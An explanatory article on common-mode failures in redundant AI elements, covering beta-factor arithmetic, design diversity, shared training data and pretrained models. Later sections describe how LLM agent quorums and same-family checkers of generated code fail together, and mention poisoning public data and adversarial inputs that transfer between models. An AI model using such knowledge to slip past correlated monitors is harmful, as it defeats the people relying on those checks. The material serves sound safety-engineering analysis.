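# Common-Mode Failures in Redundant AI Elements and How to Assess Them in Each Redundancy Scheme

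## What redundancy and common-mode failure are

Redundancy means giving one task to two or more elements so that the system still works when one fails. Airliners have several flight computers for this reason, and nuclear plants have several sets of shutdown instruments. A common-mode failure occurs when redundant elements fail in the same way because of one shared cause, so the redundancy gives little or no protection. Engineers have known about this problem in hardware and ordinary software for decades. It now also applies to AI elements, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images or a language model that checks another model's answers.

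A well-documented common-mode failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a hot standby that the on-board computer would switch to if the active unit failed. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, found that both units stopped about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, when each tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. The standby stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The on-board computer then had no working unit to switch to, and it read a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data. As a result,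 it swung the engine nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up.

The value that overflowed was horizontal bias, an internal variable that depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 moved sideways considerably faster in early flight than Ariane 4, the rocket it inherited the software from. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had earlier found seven variables that could overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin kept the values safe. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias, and nobody ran the unit through a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have exposed the fault.

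The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any software exception. That rule makes sense if an exception means a broken component and a healthy spare is available. The board traced the rule to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Neither unit had a physical fault, and any additional copies would have shut down too.

### Random faults and systematic faults

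Random hardware faults come from wear and other physical degradation, and occur at unpredictable times. Two identical pumps seldom wear out in the same hour, so a second identical pump is good protection against these faults. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, manufacturing or operation of the equipment. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the resulting failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, process, procedures or the like can eliminate. Every copy of a design has the same systematic faults, and the same input triggers them in every copy.

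*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes two further cases. At NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, a latent software fault shut down the primary flight server. The secondary server ran the same software and also shut down, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost at once after touching down at Taipei. This disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other sign of the problem, which showed that the fault was rare but not that the three computers would fail separately.

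A deterministic failure can still have a probability because the inputs are uncertain: nobody knows when the system will next meet a situation that triggers the fault. If one situation in 1,000 triggers it, the element fails once in 1,000 demands on average, and an identical copy with the same inputs fails on exactly the same demands.

### Diversity and independence

Diversity is deliberate difference between redundant elements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its nuclear safety glossary that the elements have different attributes "so as to reduce the possibility of common cause failure". Its examples include different manufacturers, design teams and working principles. A plant might shut down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit, so that an error in the pressure logic leaves the temperature logic working. For AI elements, the difference can lie in the training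 data, sensors, model design, hardware, developers or task definition. Redundancy does not require diversity, as the IAEA's definition of redundancy covers both identical and diverse alternatives.

Two elements are statistically independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. A project can add diversity by hiring a second team or fitting a second type of sensor, but somebody still has to check whether the resulting elements are independent, because even two vision networks from different companies may both fail in fog.

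In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand calls it positive dependence when one element's failure makes the other's more likely. This is usually the relevant kind of dependence in risk analysis, but the opposite also occurs. If two machines heat or shake each other, stopping one reduces the stress on the other and makes it less likely to fail.

### Common-cause and common-mode failure

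In the IAEA's usage, a common-cause failure is the failure of two or more elements through one shared cause, and a common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same way. Suppose low sun dazzles two cameras. If both perception networks miss the same pedestrian, the failure is common-mode. If one network misses the pedestrian and the other reports a lorry that is not there, the failure is common-cause but not common-mode. The difference matters because two elements that fail differently will disagree, and comparing their outputs can reveal the failure.

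Many texts use "common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" interchangeably, and Ashmore and colleagues treat "common cause" as the safety standard IEC 61508's wording for common-mode failure. Others distinguish the two. The ISO definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, a glossary for the drilling industry, requires only that different items fail in the same way, even if the causes differ. Readers who compare failure figures from two industries should therefore check which failures each figure includes.

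Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an element failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities between the elements, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. On Ariane 5, the root cause was an unprotected data conversion and the coupling factor was identical software.

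Common-mode failures need not happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of a room full of gas detectors, where rising humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but quite a long time may pass between one failure and the next. If nobody tests the detectors in the meantime, the room can end up without protection, because a failed backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

### Four redundancy schemes

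A redundancy scheme is the arrangement of elements that do or check the same task, and the rule that turns their outputs into one action. The adjudicator is the voter, comparator or switch that applies this rule. Four schemes cover most designs.

- **M-out-of-N vote:** the system acts when at least M of its N elements call for the action, for example when two of three sensors report excess pressure.
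- **Compared pair:** two elements do the same work, and if their outputs differ the system goes to a safe state, such as a controlled stop.
- **Primary with monitor:** one element does the work while another watches it and can block its output or trigger a fallback.
- **Standby:** a spare waits, running or switched off, and takes over when the active element fails, as the second inertial unit on Ariane 5 should have done.

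### The arithmetic

Take two elements that each fail once in 1,000 demands, so that p = 0.001. The joint failure rate is the share of cases on which both fail. If the two are independent, the product rule gives it:

p × p = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is once in a million. Redundancy is appealing mostly because this multiplication turns two mediocre elements into a very good pair.

To allow for shared causes, engineers often use a single number called the beta factor, the fraction of an element's failures that they assume to strike its redundant partners too. Rausand describes it as the most common model for the purpose. It splits an element's failures into a shared part, β, and an independent part, 1 − β. The pair fails if the shared cause strikes, or if both elements happen to fail separately on the same demand, so the joint rate is approximately:

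βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With a beta factor of 10% this becomes:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The result is roughly 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the independent figure, even though nine failures in ten are separate. The shared part supplies over 99% of the total. A third element would hardly help, because it shrinks only the independent part. The two parts would be equal only if beta dropped to about 0.001, or one shared failure in every thousand. Identical software on identical inputs has a beta of 1 for software faults, so those faults make the pair fail as often as a single element.

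Zio (2025), in a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, makes the same point with much less reliable components, each of which fails with probability 0.2. With fifteen of them in parallel, the calculated probability of total failure is below one in ten billion. But they all share a power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000. The true probability of total failure is therefore at least 1 in 100,000, more than 100,000 times the first estimate.

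The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a failure hits either one element or all of them. In a group of three, it leaves out shared causes that disable exactly two elements, which is enough to defeat a two-out-of-three vote. A checklist in IEC 61508 gives beta values between 1% and 10% for sensors, but that range is for conventional safety instruments, and we can't assume it holds for two neural networks.

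### What changes with AI elements

Apart from hardware faults, the failures of an AI element are systematic. A trained network with fixed parameters computes the same function in every copy, so running three copies on three computers protects against a failed chip but does not help when the network cannot recognise a pedestrian. Two copies of a language model may answer the same question differently, because language models often choose words with some randomness, but both copies lack whatever the model never learned.

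A machine learning model's behaviour comes from its training data. In conventional safety software, somebody writes down what the program must do, and reviewers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the formal specification, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a word-for-word adoption of an ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety. The report warns, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Repair is also harder, because adding training data to deal with one hazard may disturb the model's handling of another, and engineers cannot test the two corrections separately.

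A missing specification also makes failures harder to count. The IAEA defines failure as the loss of the ability to function within acceptance criteria. If nobody has written complete criteria, as with "recognise anything on the road that matters", two competent engineers can disagree over whether an output was a failure. Any estimate of the joint failure rate is then open to the same disagreement.

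AI elements also often fail silently, giving a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. The Ariane units declared that they had failed, but a perception network that misses a cyclist simply reports an empty lane. That report does not trigger a standby switch, and a voter that receives it from three networks finds that they agree. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the difficulty is partly that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and existing methods struggle to tell whether a new input falls within that coverage.

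The National Academies also count a 5% error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, as excellent performance, whereas conventional methods allow critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. If both figures were rates per demand, seven independent networks with 5% error would close that gap, since all seven would fail together less than once in a billion demands. With a beta factor of 10%, all the networks would fail together about once in 200 demands, whether there were seven or seventy.

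Engineers and researchers have drawn three different conclusions. Some would rely on diverse AI elements because they think enough difference in data, sensors and design makes joint failures acceptably rare. Others would add conventional components that are simple enough to specify and verify, and that can block a dangerous output whatever the model does. A third group distrusts any general answer and would assess how dependent the elements' failures are in each system before claiming a safety benefit from redundancy.

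## How one failure mode reaches several AI elements

A shared cause of failure can enter at any point in an AI element's life, from its specification to an update installed years later. Each kind of diversity protects against only some of these causes. Two different networks that read one camera will both fail if mud covers the lens. A team could instead use a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and train a separate network of the same design for each. Mud on the lens then matters less, but both networks will learn any mistake that the annotators made in both training sets.

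The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) contains an early attempt to match kinds of diversity to the faults they resist. It came from a working group of engineers at Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations. The paper calls diversity "dissimilarity" and lists five kinds.

| What differs | How it differs | What it should resist |
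|---|---|---|
| Training data | The elements learn from different datasets | Corruption of a training set; noise |
| Model | One element is, say, a decision tree and the other a neural network | Weaknesses of one kind of model |
| Implementation | The teams embed the models with different software frameworks | Faults in a development framework |
| Inputs | Different sensor chains feed the elements | Local weaknesses of an element |
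| Hardware | The elements run on different hardware | Hardware failures |

The group presented this as a proposal, without measurements. It also doubted that engineers could easily achieve such differences, because they mostly choose machine learning where no other technique works as well, so a second, really different solution may not exist. The list has no row for the specification, the labelling rules or a common pretrained model, so two elements that differ on all five rows can still fail together.

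### Specification

Suppose a carmaker orders pedestrian detectors from two suppliers. Delseny and colleagues point out that a dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users. If both suppliers collect pictures of people on foot, both networks may miss a person in a wheelchair, even if their designs and chips differ. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" only moves the ambiguity to another word. In practice, the training examples determine what each network learns to detect. If the two teams resolve the ambiguity differently when they choose examples, their detectors will sometimes disagree, which can expose the problem. The detectors probably won't disagree in this way if both teams follow the same data-collection plan.

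Separate development teams give less protection against shared failures than one might expect. Ashmore and colleagues report that on Boeing's 7J7 project, which led to the 777's flight control system, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence irreparably lost. Something similar happens with AI programmers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, and the shared failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

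Defining the elements' tasks differently does block this route. One element can look for pedestrians while another reports only whether the road ahead is clear, which does not depend on what counts as a pedestrian. Both would still miss a hole in the road if neither requirement covered holes.

### Training data and labels

Separate datasets can have the same gaps. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few examples of faulty hardware, calibration or firmware. Two teams could train on entirely different public datasets and both have many examples of rain but none of cracked lenses.

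Even separate data collection does little to stop datasets from missing the same rare events. If an event appears in one camera frame in a million and two teams each draw 100,000 frames independently, each team has about a 90% chance of collecting no example of it, and there is about an 82% chance that neither team has one. To close this gap, someone has to think of the event and look for examples of it.

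The overlap is much more direct with language models, because developers train them on large parts of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google erred on the same forecasting questions and in the same direction, and it names shared training data as one possible reason among several. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. An attacker who plants bad examples in a popular public source may also affect every model that learns from it. Separate datasets block that attack if their sources are also separate.

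*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposed that redundant elements should use different models, different learning data and different development teams. Elements that differ in all these ways can still share labelling rules. Suppose an annotation guide excludes anyone more than half hidden behind a parked car. A camera network and a lidar network trained on labels that follow this guide would both learn to treat a mostly hidden child as background. If the test set was labelled under the same guide, testing would not reveal the failure, because ignoring the child would count as correct.

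Teams can unintentionally make redundant elements more likely to share labeling errors. To save work, an annotator may draw a box around an object once, in the lidar scan, and let software copy the box into the camera image. A misplaced box then produces wrong labels for both sensors. Using different sensors and network designs does not prevent this. Preventing it requires separate labeling guides and annotators, or an element that does not learn from those labels.

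### Pretrained models and training methods

Many developers start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it for their own task. If the pretrained model cannot tell a pale trailer from a pale sky, a pedestrian detector and an obstacle detector built on it may both inherit the weakness, unless fine-tuning corrects it. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's answers, has a similar effect when several elements are distilled from the same larger model, because they learn from its wrong answers too.

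*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also accepts images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. This is probably because Meta built the image model on the related text model.

AI elements from different vendors can still share a pretrained model and its failures. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, the checker should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem notes that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model or fine-tune the same base. Elements that use different sensors can also share a model. The radar system in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) passes its signals through Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained model for images and text. A camera system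 built on Qwen2.5-VL would share that model's gaps, even though radar and cameras rely on almost entirely different physics. To avoid sharing a model, engineers have to know where each one came from, and suppliers may not tell them.

Models with separate origins can still behave similarly because they were trained in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that feedback training, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly, may push different vendors' models toward the same patterns of confidence. It also notes that all three models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Both factors are plausible explanations, but the study did not separate their effects from that of shared data.

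AI elements can fail together because they share a bias toward answering yes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. In just over half of the pairings, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%, so both models must have accepted some of the same false claims. For example, if two models each accept 60% of false claims, at least 20% of those claims must be accepted by both. The researchers did not trace the bias to a training method, but their result shows that diversity cannot eliminate shared errors when each model accepts this many false claims. Engineers may gain more by correcting the bias than by adding another model that has it.

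### Sensors and preprocessing

Dirt, glare or damage at a sensor affects every network that uses it, so a second network on the same camera gives no protection against them, but a second type of sensor often does. Possenti and colleagues give the example of direct sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But they warn that many methods for combining sensors assume the sensors' problems are independent, which can be false for calibration faults, software faults and combinations of faults.

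Calibration data record each sensor's position and direction. Suppose a technician replaces the roof rack that carries a camera and a lidar, and enters the wrong angle for the rack. Both sensors produce clean data, but both wrongly place a cyclist in the neighbouring lane. Software that gives more weight to the clearer sensor cannot correct the error, because neither sensor appears faulty.

Late data is just as hard to detect in a single frame. To simulate timing faults, Possenti and colleagues delay camera and lidar frames by up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time. If one preprocessing computer serves several networks and falls behind, they all receive sharp frames that show objects in their old positions.

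Faults can also combine. A small crack in a lens lets in moisture, and the condensation scatters light in ways that may look like ordinary clutter in the scene. A fault detector designed for single faults may miss this combined fault. The researchers added the faults in their examples to recorded data and did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

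Sensors that use different physics can still fail in the same way if their processing makes the same assumptions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object. Both sensors detect the object, but the algorithms sometimes fail to distinguish it from the background and discard it.

Different sensors also back each other up only partially. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses Cassel and colleagues' term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" to mean that each sensor preserves only part of the information the vehicle needs. A radar can still find the car ahead when the sun blinds the camera, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. A vehicle can therefore have three sensors but no redundancy for reading traffic lights.

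### Hardware, compilers and updates

The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors, software and manufacturers. On one flight, the air conditioning failed, and both elevator and aileron computers failed too. They came from a batch with a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the spoiler and elevator computers then took over successfully. Similarly, two very different neural networks may both stop if they run on identical chips in one hot enclosure, and using different chips would help more than using different training data.

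Each primary flight computer on the Boeing 777 has three lanes with different processors. These processors require different compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, so a compiler fault should affect only one lane. For AI elements, the software that converts a trained network to run on the vehicle's chip is a comparable weak point. If two networks go through the same converter and it mishandles one operation, both can pass their laboratory tests and fail on the road. Delseny and colleagues' "implementation" row covers this case.

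Updates can remove diversity that a system already had. In the NATS air traffic outage, recent changes had exposed the latent fault that then shut down both servers. An operator who updates every element on the same night has no healthy element to fall back on if the update introduces a fault. Ashmore and colleagues mention keeping an older version running beside the new one as a simple protection. This may work if the update only improved performance, but it is a bad idea if the update fixed a safety problem. Retraining can also reduce diversity, but more slowly. If engineers respond to each incident by adding the same new examples to every element's training set, the elements may become more alike each time.

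### A change in the environment

An unfamiliar environment can affect all the elements at once even when every sensor and computer works. Ashmore and colleagues describe a case from conventional software, in which a military aircraft's computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Developers had tested the aircraft thoroughly, and dozens were in service. It had enough momentum to coast through the failure, and the pilot did not notice. Giving each computer its own sensors would probably not have helped, because working sensors would all have reported the same speed.

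The same weather can affect some elements more than others. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics* tested camera and radar systems in fog and light snow, which were left out of the training data. The camera system's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. The radar systems stayed above 0.44 in all conditions. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares lidar and radar detectors on the K-Radar driving dataset using average precision, a detection score out of 100. The lidar detector Voxel-RCNN fell from 81.8 in normal weather to 48.8 in fog and 37.2 in heavy snow, while the radar detector RTNH scored 49.9, 52.8 and 44.5 in the same conditions.

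In these tests, fog made the camera fail, lowered the lidar's score by about 40%, and left the radar largely unaffected. The two studies use different measures, so only the changes within each system are comparable. The radar's slightly better score in fog also suggests that the foggy scenes were easier in some other respect, which may affect the lidar figures too. But the physical explanation is well established. The review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) explains that water on a camera lens blurs the image and that raindrops and snowflakes reflect laser light and clutter the lidar signal, while radar remains robust. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) likewise found that a lidar-camera combination collapsed in fog because of backscatter, and that replacing the lidar with radar restored basic visibility.

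The *RADE-Net* comparison also suggests that a second sensor may add little when the weather degrades both. In heavy snow, a detector that combined camera and lidar scored 36.9, about the same as the 37.2 for lidar alone. The beta-factor model cannot represent such partial effects.

A radar helps in fog because fog interferes with light, but radar doesn't help with a type of vehicle that no training set contains. Even if every sensor captures the vehicle perfectly, every network may still misjudge what it is or how it will move.

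### Inputs crafted to mislead

An input that an attacker alters to mislead one model often misleads others too. Ghanem cites work by Demontis and colleagues, who found that this transfer depends on how much structure the models share. An attacker without access to the target system may therefore be able to develop the altered input on a similar model, and keeping the target secret gives limited protection.

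Attacks differ from bad weather because an attacker deliberately searches for a weakness that the elements share. Two elements may almost never fail together in ordinary driving and still share a weakness that an attacker can find and use repeatedly. Different model structures make it harder for an attack on one element to work on another, and a second type of sensor forces the attacker to falsify two physical measurements. A check that does not rely on a trained model can also help with the properties it covers. None of these measures restores training data that an attacker corrupted before any of the elements learned from it.

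### Language-model agents that share evidence

Some organisations now ask several language-model agents to approve an action before it goes ahead. Even if the agents run on different models, they may look at the same monitoring data, retrieve the same document or call the same tool. He and Yu (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that three votes may then amount to only one independent source of evidence.

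One example is a proposal to delete a copy of a database. The rule allows deletion only if nobody is using the copy, but it has three active queries. A monitoring service wrongly reports zero. Three agents all read this report, so each has reason to approve. Two other sources, the network traffic records and the database's own status page, show that the copy is in use. If each agent had read a different source, two of the three would have had grounds to object. Using different models would not correct the false report, but with separate sources even three copies of one model could disagree.

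He and Yu measure the exposure as the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough agents to authorise the action. Suppose three of five agents must approve, and three of the five rely on one outdated data feed. The count is then one. The count also depends on how far upstream the analyst looks. It appears to take two faults to reach two agents that use separate data services, but one fault is enough if both services read from the same database.

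In a simulation by He and Yu, a two-out-of-three vote with one fault in the evidence authorised an unsafe action in 97.3% of cases when three copies of a model shared the evidence, 96.8% when three different models shared it, and 6.7% when one model was used with three separate sources. The simulation used a programmed chance that a fault would mislead an agent, and this comparison left out any weakness common to a model family, so it could hardly have found a benefit from different models. Real models might differ in whether they detect an odd-looking report. The researchers wrote 120 test tasks to find out, but left the test on real models for later.

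One agent can also pass its failure to another. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), pairs of agents that ran on the same model both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed, and using another vendor's model reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Some pairs worked in sequence, so one agent's poor result became the other's input. The second agent may then fail even if it shares no weakness with the first, and the remedy is to give it direct access to the original evidence.

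### One model family as builder and checker

Software teams increasingly use language models to write, review and test code. Ghanem calls these roles builder, defender and breaker, and examines what happens when one model family fills all three. The arrangement resembles a primary with two monitors, but Ghanem argues that a model tends to accept as correct the same patterns it tends to produce. Suppose the model has learned from public code that often copies text into memory without checking its length. As builder, it writes code of this kind. As defender, it doesn't flag the code, because the pattern is familiar from training. As breaker, it may never try an overlong text, because the same training shaped what it treats as normal input.

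Ghanem lists six things that the roles can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and context, the method of checking, and the standard used to judge the result. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and part of the model lineage. The training data usually still overlaps, and switching does not help if all the roles read the same instructions or retrieve the same documents.

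Checks that do not come from a trained model can restore independence for the faults they cover. A memory-safety tool detects the overlong copy whether or not the code looks normal. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes, may trigger it. A formal proof can rule it out, within the proof's assumptions. None of these checks would detect that a program lets the wrong person see a medical record if the specification permits it. That error is in the requirement, and only the people responsible for the requirement can decide what it should have been.

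Human review is another option, but it can also lose its independence, because a reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt the model's assumptions. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the verdict.

Ghanem says the claim that all three roles fail together is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it across all three. Related studies of pairs of generated programs, and of models that judge other models, indirectly support it. Other evidence suggests that automated checking can work well. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities. However, the organisers had planted those vulnerabilities, so the result shows that such systems can find flaws somebody else introduced. It doesn't show whether a model family can find the flaws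 it introduces itself, which is the worry about relying on a single family.

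## The view that diverse AI elements can be relied on

Supporters of diversity accept that redundant elements can share failures, but they argue that elements built differently enough will fail together so rarely that a system can depend on them, even if no single element is good enough on its own. Software engineers have debated this claim since the 1970s, and their main results apply to trained models with little change.

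### N-version programming and its use with AI

In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another, often using different languages and algorithms. All the versions run on the same inputs, and an adjudicator compares their outputs, usually choosing the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults.

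Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, and so did the makers of several railway signalling systems. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure of such a system that had been traced to a software design fault, but they call this weak evidence. Versions did sometimes disagree in service, but a transient hardware fault can also cause a disagreement. The Airbus aircraft's certification did not rely on the diversity. Littlewood and colleagues see diversity partly as insurance, because software projects vary a lot in quality and a second version protects against the first being unusually bad.

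deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, extend N-version programming to separately trained models, which might differ in design, training data or vendor. They borrow a rule from distributed computing, under which 3f + 1 elements can still agree on a correct output when up to f of them behave arbitrarily badly. Tolerating one bad model therefore takes four. In one of their examples, a car has five decision modules that use different sensors or algorithms. Four judge an object to be a plastic bag, the fifth mistakes it for a person, and the car drives on. But suppose the object is a person, and the four modules share a gap in their training data. The vote then overrules the only module that was right. The 3f + 1 rule doesn't help, because it assumes that no more than f modules fail, and one shared cause can break that limit.

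Voting can also happen inside a single AI element. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose a vote among several detectors that warn when an input looks unfamiliar. They do not count some well-known detectors as redundant on their own, because these detectors use the same function that produces the network's confidence scores.

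### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why program versions written by separate teams tend to fail together. Of all the versions of a program that competent teams might write, let d(x) be the share that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. For AI elements, d(x) is the share that get x wrong among all the models developers might train for the task.

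A project that hires a team in effect draws one version at random. The chance that this version fails on a random input is the average difficulty:

p = E[d(x)]

Now suppose the project hires two teams that work separately. On a given input x, the first version fails with probability d(x), and so does the second, so both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure rate:

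E[d(x)²] = p² + Var(d)

This follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even though the teams never communicated. When the first version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the second version is more likely to fail too.

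Suppose that 10% of versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that no version fails on the rest. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. That is 100 times the rate if failures were independent, because once one version has failed, the other fails with probability 0.1. The earlier example with a beta factor of 10% gave the same result.

The same average failure rate can go with very different joint failure rates. In each row of this table, a single version fails once in 1,000 inputs:

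| Inputs that cause failures | Share of versions that fail on each | Joint failure rate of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% of inputs | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Each version's failure rate is not enough to distinguish these cases. In the bottom row, every team follows the same mistaken labelling rule, so a second element adds no protection.

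The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a project might have produced. A particular pair may do better than this average, and two versions that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. However, the engineers need evidence about their own pair before they can claim either.

Adding versions to a majority vote also makes failure more likely on inputs where most versions fail. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a single version gets it wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three 65% and a vote of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting beats a single version on average if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail. Voting can still help when a few inputs do, but those inputs limit how reliable the system can become.

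### How forced diversity can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model leaves the differences between versions to chance. A project can instead force diversity by requiring the teams to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Let method A have difficulty d_A(x) and average failure rate p_A, and let method B have d_B(x) and p_B. The joint failure rate of one version from each method is:

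E[d_A(x) × d_B(x)] = p_A × p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than two independent versions would.

In the earlier example, suppose again that each method has a 10% failure rate on its own hardest 1% of inputs and never fails elsewhere. The joint failure rate now depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

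- **Complete overlap:** 1 in 10,000, as before.
- **10% overlap:** 1 in 100,000.
- **1% overlap:** 1 in 1,000,000, the same as for independent versions.
- **No overlap:** the versions never fail together.

If the two methods failed independently, their failures would overlap by 1% through chance alone. To reach that level, engineers must remove every tendency for the same inputs to be hard for both methods. They can still gain a lot without reaching it, since reducing the overlap from 100% to 10% makes joint failures ten times rarer.

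Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, derived the same result for hardware components of different designs. Other things being equal, a pair with forced diversity is no worse than a pair drawn from a single population. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions made with method A. Littlewood also thought the covariance would probably not be negative in practice. For two-out-of-three votes, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody could verify.

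### Separate sensors and the cost of testing

Using different sensors is a natural way to make different inputs hard for each AI element. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built its approach on this idea. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel produces its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company ran a separate fleet of development cars on each. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

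Mobileye argues that this design also greatly reduces the data needed for testing. In its safety methodology, Mobileye multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the system's probability, and it validates each channel against a much weaker target than the whole system must meet. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the requirement at tens of thousands of hours of data per channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses all its sensors into one model. For example, if each channel fails in one hour out of 20,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 400 million hours.

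*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out an earlier form of the argument with three subsystems and a majority vote. The target is one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take over a billion hours of driving, about as much as 3.3 million American drivers do in a year. The argument does not require full independence. It assumes that the joint failure rate of any two subsystems is at most c times the product of their separate rates. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a danger that isn't there with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most:

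6 × c × p²

With c = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of mistake at most about once in 77,000 hours. With c = 100, the limit is about once in 775,000 hours, so a hundredfold excess of joint failures requires only about ten times as much testing.

The paper's reason for expecting a small c is that sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works better than cameras in bad weather, but it can react to irrelevant metal objects that seldom affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make a camera miss an object and a lidar report one that isn't there. This reasoning covers known physical effects but not shared labels or road users missing from every training set.

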